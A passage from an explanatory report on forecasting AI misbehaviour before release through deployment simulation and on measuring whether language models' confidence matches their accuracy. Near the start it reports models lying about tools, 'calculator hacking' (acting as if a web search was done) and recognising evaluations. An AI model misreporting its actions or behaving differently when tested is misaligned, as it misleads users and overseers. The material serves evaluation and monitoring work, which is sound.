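| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The forecast of a threefold rise in lying about tools was almost exactly right. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming that the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

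Assuming no change was hard to beat overall. Deployment simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. The first group favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong there by at least a factor of 1.5. Developers also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Still, the simulation can sometimes predict a large increase, which assuming no change can never do.

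Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For large changes in the rate of prohibited content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong involved extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts for that content, so they could not indicate a direction. Without these three cases, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, which still favours the simulation but is much weaker evidence.

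To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The simulation had run the model through different software from the live product, which the team says it has since fixed. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

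The search for unlisted failures has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period. One success on a fairly common failure is weak evidence of how well the audit would find others.

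The method largely solves the problem of models recognising tests. When asked whether conversations were evaluations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of traditional tests.

Simulating agents is harder, because they read and change files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model shown a real session and a simulated one, and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the imitating model got access to the original session, the code as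 it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, the model triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can give an outsider a rough idea of which faults are common, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

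### Rare failures and missing users

A simulation can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing none in 100,000 independent replies is (1 − *p*)^100,000. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.00003, so finding no cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000, or 3,000 cases in 100 million replies. If the grader detects only half of the cases, that rate doubles to about 6 per 100,000. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

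Small groups of users present a similar problem. If 0.1% of conversations are in a particular dialect, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about 100 of them. A developer can sample more conversations from that group and correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall failure rate. The grader must also recognise the failure. The 20 faults in OpenAI's study do not include ordinary mistakes, so a model that misunderstood Hausa could do well on all 20. A grader that is weak in Hausa could miss the mistakes even if the developer added such mistakes to the list.

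OpenAI's study left out people who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. It also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and software that uses the models through OpenAI's API. The forecasts may not hold for any of these. Old conversations also can't represent new uses, and a more capable model or a new tool may attract requests that nobody made before.

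Replayed conversations probably also under-represent people whom earlier models served badly, because many of them will have stopped using the product. Williams and colleagues did not study departed users, so this is an inference, but the effect could be large. Suppose 500 of 10,000 new users write in a language that the model handles badly. If 80% of those 500 leave, compared with 20% of the others, 100 of the remaining 7,700 users write in that language. Their share has fallen from 5% to 1.3%, which makes the blind spot look less important than it is. Developers could reduce this bias by sampling conversations from people's first days with the product, before most of the badly served users have left.

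### Monitoring after release

Some failures will become visible only after release, as sycophancy did, so developers need a way to notice them quickly. The fifth step of deployment simulation makes this possible by applying the same grader before and after release. If the rate after release is well above the forecast, either the model or the simulation needs investigation.

A change in the rate does not always come from the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes in users' requests and updates to the system prompt may both have contributed. A developer can separate these effects from those of a new model by keeping some users on the old model for a few weeks and comparing both groups over the same period.

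User complaints can reveal faults that no grader is looking for, though only those that users notice. OpenAI's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has a section on how the models perform in cases that users had flagged.

Developers can also learn from failures that other developers publish. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports from the previous six months. The most useful reports for finding blind spots would break down failure rates by language, user group and product setting, as OpenAI did by personality when it traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins.

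## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy on unfamiliar questions

Users and graders can report only the failures they recognise, but a developer can measure a model's confidence on every answer. Developers can use low confidence to find blind spots, and applications can use it to decide which questions to decline, but both uses depend on confidence falling wherever accuracy falls. However, in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that machine-learning models' uncertainty estimates get worse as the data move away from the training data. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models had some ability to judge their own answers, but *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) notes that this ability does not transfer reliably across tasks.

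### Three ways to measure confidence

One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. In a multiple-choice test, the developer uses the probability of the model's most likely option. This needs no extra computing, but many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. It also works less well for long answers, because the model divides its probability among many ways of wording the same answer.

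Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, which works with any model. But the percentage is generated text, so it depends on the wording of the prompt and on what tuning taught the model to write.

The third measure is agreement among repeated answers. The developer asks the same question several times and calculates the share of answers that match. For open-ended questions, the developer first has to group the answers by meaning. *Mind the Gap* (2025) did this for clinical questions with semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers spread over more meanings. Repeated sampling takes several times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look confident.

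These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 choices that GPT-4.1 made in a task with images, 53% of which were correct. The model's token probabilities averaged 97%, 44 points above its accuracy, while its stated confidence averaged 55%, only 2 points above. Developers therefore need to report which measure they used.

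### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts *N* answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 80–90%. If group *b* has *n*_*b* answers, acc(*b*) is the share that are right and conf(*b*) is their average confidence, then

ECE = Σ_*b* (*n*_*b* / *N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

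Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that states 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% right has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

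A model can also rank its answers fairly well while its percentages are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, leaving 87. The model's average rating was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%), giving an ECE of 51 points. Its AUROC was still 0.71, and it solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. The ratings could help a mathematician decide which problem to try first, but the AUROC is imprecise because the model solved only nine problems, some of them with related methods.

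Developers can correct confidence percentages that are consistently too high by rescaling them. Rescaling can't fix a poor ranking of answers, because it leaves them in the same order.

### A blind spot that calibration error misses

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. Of these, 950 are about familiar material, and 92% of them are right (874). The other 50 are about unfamiliar material, and 52% of them are right (26). Overall, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so accuracy matches confidence and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the model is overconfident by 38 percentage points on the unfamiliar questions.

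The two gaps cancel because ECE averages accuracy across each confidence group before comparing it with confidence. The model is underconfident by 2 points on 95% of the questions and overconfident by 38 points on the other 5%, so the average gap is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 38 = 0. Narrower confidence groups would not reveal the problem because every answer has the same confidence. Developers must therefore compare confidence with accuracy separately in each slice.

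In this example, 50 questions are enough. The margin of error for 52% accuracy is about 14 points, so the model's overconfidence is probably between 24 and 52 points. Smaller gaps need many more questions. If accuracy is *a* and the gap is *g*, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level takes about

7.84 × *a*(1 − *a*) / *g*²

questions. With accuracy near 80%, that is about 125 questions for a gap of 10 points and 500 for a gap of 5.

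For small slices, average confidence minus accuracy is a better measure than ECE, because ECE counts every chance difference between the two as an error. For a perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over five confidence levels from 50% to 90%, ECE would average about 10 points with 50 answers and about 3 with 500. The simple difference has no such bias, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. With several hundred answers, a developer can report both.

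### Declining to answer

An application can abstain when confidence falls below a threshold, by declining to answer or passing the question to a person. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but also fewer answers. The best threshold depends on how serious an error is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, so it is worth giving only if *p* is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets *k* at 4, which makes the threshold 80%.

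With that penalty, the model in the example would answer all 1,000 questions. It would earn an average of 0.60 points on each familiar question (0.92 − 4 × 0.08) and lose an average of 1.40 points on each unfamiliar one (0.52 − 4 × 0.48), for a total of 500. Declining the 50 unfamiliar questions would raise the total to 570, but no confidence threshold can separate them from the familiar ones when every answer has the same confidence.

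Accuracy alone does not show how often a model abstains. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.8% of the things they were asked about, but Llama was wrong 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, mainly because Llama declined more often. A model can also abstain too often, as GPT-5 Mini did when it declined about half of the questions.

Some knowledge tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a score equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to *k* = 1. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 79% accuracy and a score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, this rate is only 4%, so some current models nearly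 always decline to answer when they lack a fact. The rate is only informative alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters has a rate of 8%.

### Low-resource languages

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Decision models are language models tuned to give a probability for each option in a choice, such as whether a request is harmful. For each model, they set a confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were right, then applied the same threshold to the other languages. The table gives averages for the 25 models.

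| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | 91.8% |
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% |
| All 13 | −3.5 points | −1.8 points | 92.6% |

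Confidence fell in every language, but on average only half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%. Setting a new threshold for each language can restore the accuracy of accepted answers, but the models could then answer only 60% of the questions in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. The developer also needs labelled questions in each language to set the threshold. Accuracy on new questions averaged 93.7% with 50 labelled questions, 94.7% with 200, and 94.9% with 500.

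These averages hide larger gaps, such as an 11.6-point rise in overconfidence on Swahili safety questions. Accuracy losses also depended on the base model. In Tamil, the eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so the lower confidence was an adequate warning of the lower accuracy.

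Du and colleagues also found that the results depend on whether a person or a language model translated the test. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored 81.2% on human translations and 87.1% on a language model's translations of the same questions. They were also less overconfident on the machine translations. A developer who translates an English test with a language model could therefore miss much of the gap.

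Poor calibration outside English can mean underconfidence as well as overconfidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in eight families of smaller models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On translated exam questions, LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language, including English. Qwen3's ECE was only slightly higher outside English (13.7%) than in English (12.1%).

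Some of LLaMA3's apparent underconfidence may come from how the study measured confidence. In Arabic, the model got 38.2% of questions right and had an ECE of 33.1%. If the probabilities of the four options added up to 100%, the chosen option would always have at least 25%, so underconfidence alone could account for no more than 13 points of that error. The model probably gave much of its probability to tokens other than the four options, which suggests a problem with the answer format more than uncertainty about the answer. However, Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between English and other languages persisted with other scoring methods and with open questions.

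### Medicine

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models' confidence on standard medical exam questions (MedQA) with their confidence on specialist questions that have ten options (MedXpertQA). The models answered 200 questions of each kind and rated their certainty from 1 to 5.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC |
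|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

On the specialist questions, only Qwen3.7-Plus's confidence ratings were clearly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The margin of error for these scores is about 0.08 or 0.09. The MedQA scores are less certain because they rest on few wrong answers, such as only eight from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. She and colleagues call their AUROC results calibration but report no ECE, so the study doesn't show whether average confidence fell along with accuracy.

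They also tested all three measures of confidence on an older model, Qwen2.5-32B. On 200 specialist questions, the AUROC was 0.39 for token probability, 0.39 for stated confidence and 0.52 for agreement among five answers. This is weaker evidence against the measures than it looks, because the model got only about 15% of the questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, nearly two thirds of its right answers were lucky, and no measure of confidence could have distinguished those from its wrong guesses. Lucky guesses cannot explain the results for the newer models that got 40% or more right.

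In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, a medical exam. Of these, 162 have no answer, including many about an organ that doesn't exist, and the correct choice is "I don't know or cannot answer". The model's stated confidence averaged 97.3%, but its accuracy was 82.7%. It got 94.6% of the questions with a correct medical option right, but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions made up 12% of the test and accounted for 148 of the model's 237 errors.

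The study does not give the model's confidence on the 162 questions alone, but the overall average sets a minimum. Even if the model had stated 100% confidence on every other question, its average on these 162 would have been about 77%, so it was overconfident by at least 68 points. The exam format probably contributed to the failure, since the prompt did not warn that some questions had no answer. In earlier work that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such warnings raised GPT-4o's rate of "I don't know" on these questions from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%.

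On 915 hard diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Sol was about as accurate as on the exam (82.4%), but its stated confidence was lower, averaging 90.8%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.4 points, compared with 14.6 on the exam. The model was much better at lowering its confidence on difficult cases than at identifying questions that had no answer.

### Very hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 expert questions in dozens of fields, and its developers ask each model to state its confidence. They report a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Large gaps count for more than in ECE, so the two figures aren't comparable. When the test came out, models typically had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, the most accurate model now gets 54.8% right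 with a calibration error of 39, while the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20.

The early figures exaggerate overconfidence because the developers kept questions that existing models had failed, as with *Humanity's First Exam*. Even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong.

Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the test and correct 1,143 questions, answers or reference solutions. The corrections lowered calibration error from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the items with a corrected question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28, which suggests that many of its confident mistakes had been reasonable answers to faulty questions.

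### When confidence does fall

Some models lower their confidence sharply when they can't know the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Fifty of these were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models' confidence dropped to about 25% on them, which was too low because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. However, the prompt told the models that 25 was the right figure for a pure guess. These fifty questions were also obviously unanswerable, whereas a question in a blind spot usually looks like any other.

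Newer models may be better calibrated on some tasks, but testing one task can miss overconfidence on others. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But when the same model answered questions from collected evidence in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On the open conjectures, the Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points.

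## Why tuning can make confidence less informative, and what else gives warning

A base model learns its probabilities under a loss that penalises overconfidence, but the objectives that developers use for preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually contain no such penalty. Pretrained models are usually well calibrated, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was poorly calibrated after RLHF. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) identifies that report as the first observation of the problem. Later work has looked for the causes, and for signals other than confidence that could warn of a blind spot.

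### Why base models are often well calibrated

Suppose a base model gives its answer to each of a set of yes-or-no questions 90% probability but is right only half the time. Its average loss is −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1, or about 1.20. Lowering its confidence to 50% would cut the loss to 0.69. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements, as long as the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

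They tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, prompt style and dataset, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its 50 answers to each question. Base models, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The DPO version of Mistral 7B was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step through mathematics, but they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, yet it often had only a modest lead over the others.

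The theory covers only questions that make up a reasonable share of the pretraining data. If the overconfident region accounts for one training question in 100,000, correcting it lowers the average loss by about 0.000005, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it. Models also learn how confident to be from examples, so without examples from a region, they don't make the training errors that would lower their confidence there.

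Fine-tuning data can also teach a model to answer confidently when it lacks the knowledge. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in the fine-tuning examples that went beyond what the base model knew. If those examples contain "I don't know" instead of confident answers, the model can learn to give that response to unfamiliar questions.

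### How reward models favour stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models. They made two identical copies of each answer and attached a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

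This bias could explain why tuned models state such high confidence, but the study's main training experiment is weak evidence for it. Ordinary PPO training used no prompts asking for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to reward. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B it lowered the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons with the SFT model. Higher accuracy probably explains much of this drop. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose by 19 points and ECE fell by 18, as expected if stated confidence had barely changed.

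In a more direct test of the explanation, the researchers added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model. For Llama3-8B, ECE was then higher than after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE rose from 17.3% to 22.2% when the model answered directly. AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51, so the stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

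### How preference tuning concentrates probability

Preference tuning can also make a model's answer probabilities more extreme even when no answer mentions confidence. Under the earlier reward formula, full optimisation with a weak penalty can turn a 70/30 split among raters into near-certainty. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

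The researchers measured four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three tuned with DPO and one with RLHF, on general, medical and science questions. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.2% to 20.1%. This range does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose these models for their poor calibration and note that the official Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well.

SFT can also harm calibration, even though it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* reports that calibration got significantly worse after instruction tuning in every open model it examined.

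### What reinforcement learning on checkable answers does

When a program checks the answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer gets the same reward at 51% confidence as at 99%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that many benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which creates a similar incentive.

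Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with GRPO on three Qwen3 models. They trained each model on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA or from OpenAI's content moderation data, then also tested it on a related dataset left out of training. Confidence was the probability of the token that gave the final decision. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with accuracy first and ECE second:

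| Test | In training? | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 80.5% / 16.8% | 81.3% / 6.0% | 83.8% / 14.8% |
| OpenBookQA | No | 91.6% / 7.2% | 91.8% / 4.3% | 94.4% / 4.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Yes | 81.8% / 17.3% | 88.1% / 3.9% | 88.8% / 10.7% |
| XSTest | No | 83.6% / 15.5% | 86.8% / 6.8% | 86.2% / 13.5% |

A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the GRPO model's error rate was 13.8% and its ECE was 13.5%, so its confidence was almost completely uninformative. The SFT model was better calibrated on all four tests, including the two unfamiliar ones.

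The starting model was already overconfident, so the table does not show that GRPO caused the overconfidence. The SFT models also answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of reasoning before answering. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers better evidence that reinforcement learning increases overconfidence. During GRPO training of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 88% to above 98%, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

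Yaldiz and colleagues also examined why the probability of the final decision token is so uninformative. They sampled 64 answers per question from the starting models, and in at least 94.6% of them the decision token had a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning could not favour cautious answers because the models produced almost none. They then replaced the reasoning in an answer with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The models switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability does not reflect uncertainty about whether the reasoning is sound.

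### Whether these probabilities were ever beliefs

A tuned model's probabilities may not be estimates of how likely it is to be right, although calling the model "overconfident" assumes that they are. A doctor who considers one diagnosis 70% likely will name it every time a colleague asks, rather than seven times in ten. Tuning similarly trains a model to choose a good answer, and a model that always makes the same choice can be doing its job well. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes the related formal point that the objectives of RLHF, DPO and several variants contain no term that rewards accurate reports of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise see no reason to expect calibration after such training, though their theory does not rule it out.

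The objection is a good reason not to judge a tuned model by these probabilities, but it doesn't give developers another warning signal. The objection is also weaker for stated confidence, because users will read "95% sure" as a claim about accuracy.

Stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could work out an author's age from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict which answers were right or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mainly showed which model had produced it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that tuned models are especially overconfident when they assess their own answers.

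### Token entropy

If models learn doubt from examples, one might expect nothing in a model to change when it meets an unfamiliar question. That goes too far. The probabilities of the individual tokens in an answer can still carry some information, which developers can summarise as token entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) ln *P*(*v*)

Here *P*(*v*) is the probability that the next token is *v*, and the developer averages *H* over the answer. This average is low when one token has nearly all the probability at every step.

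*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested token entropy on small tuned models. On FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change, accuracy was 22.9% for facts from before the training cutoff and 2.0% for facts from after 2025. Token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones there with an AUROC of 0.77. It reached only 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, probably because a model has often seen the popular wrong answer and can write it fluently. Token entropy may therefore detect missing facts better than falsehoods the model has learned.

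On school mathematics, the signal had an AUROC of 0.72, but answer length alone achieved 0.85. A developer should compare any new signal with simple ones like answer length before adopting it.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. It equals −Σ *p*_*i* ln *p*_*i*, where *p*_*i* is the share of answers with meaning *i*. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, a seven-to-three split between two meanings gives 0.61, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. A mistake that the model repeats every time also gives 0, so semantic entropy gives no warning of it.

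Liu found that tuning can make this failure common. For 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers fell into one group. On those questions, semantic entropy is by definition no better than chance, while token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60. On a subset of 200 questions, the share with all answers in one group was 28.5% for the tuned version of Qwen3-14B and 1% for its base model.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 40% figure comes from grouping answers that share enough pairs of letters. Grouping by embeddings raised it to 79%. A stricter rule, which matches two answers only if each implies the other, gave a rate between 6% and 9% on the 200-question subset. In a test of 50 questions, raising the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200 reduced the rate from 32% to 8%. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.3 groups out of a possible ten, which suggests that the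 letter-pair method often counted a change of wording as a change of meaning.

Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO rather than SFT, but the evidence is weak. In the Zephyr family, the number of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 0 to 3 out of 200 after SFT, and to 8 after DPO. The average number of groups per question fell by about the same amount at each stage. Tülu 3, which used a different recipe, had only one such question in 200 at the end of training. Developers therefore need to measure this rate on their own model before they rely on semantic entropy.

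A model can also repeat the same mistakes after SFT. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) used 1,877 synthetic tasks to train a model to diagnose failures in AI training runs. Most of the errors that remained after SFT were identical across samples, so repeated sampling would have missed them.

### Probes on internal activations

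A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. To build one, a developer has the model answer some questions, labels each answer as right or wrong, and trains the classifier on the activations for those answers. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes on seven datasets and five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe, and simple linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat on data similar to their training data.

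The probes did clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Their performance dropped most when the type of task also changed, for instance from trivia to multiple choice. More complex probes generally had larger drops, probably because they had learned patterns specific to one dataset. Performance dropped less with compact inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, than with raw activations.

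In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on short benchmark questions and applied them to long texts about 500 people, places and works. Probes with compact inputs were competitive with probes trained on a few labelled long texts and with methods based on repeated sampling, though results varied between settings.

These findings refine the argument that doubt has to be learned. The activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but training a probe to extract it requires labelled examples, and the trained probe transfers only partly. A developer who has no examples from a blind spot therefore can't train the probe on it.

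### Disagreement between models

A developer can ask several models the same question, instead of sampling one model repeatedly, and measure how many give an answer other than the most common one. This can expose a mistake that one model makes every time, if the others do not share it.

Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of a set of unfamiliar questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.8% (0.2³), and even then their wrong answers may differ. If half of each model's errors come from the same gap in the web text they all learned from, all three are wrong on at least 10%. When they also repeat the same popular mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. Fine-tuned copies of one base model are particularly poor checks on each other because they share all its pretraining gaps. Models from different companies can also fail together, as 15 of 18 did on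 one spatial puzzle in *Humanity's First Exam*.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Liu did not test one, because users of a finished model usually have only that model. A developer could train several, but this would be very expensive at the size of current models.

### Distance from the training data

To measure a question's distance from the training data, the developer converts the question into an embedding, finds the most similar examples in a sample of that data and averages their similarity to the question. A low average suggests that the question is unfamiliar. The method requires no answers or labels, so it is useful for deciding which slices to test first.

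Distance from the training data is less useful for predicting errors. A question about an obscure river may closely resemble thousands of training questions about other rivers, even though the training data don't contain the fact needed to answer it. An easy question in an odd format can look distant even if the model answers it correctly. The measured distance also depends on which training stage the comparison sample comes from.

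Outsiders usually have no training data to compare questions with. Liu used other TruthfulQA questions as the reference set, so the measure reflects how unusual a question is within the test rather than how unfamiliar it is to the model. Combining this measure with token entropy gave an AUROC of only about 0.54.

### What calibration-aware training recovers

Developers can also put the missing penalty back into training. One choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence *c* and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

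*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

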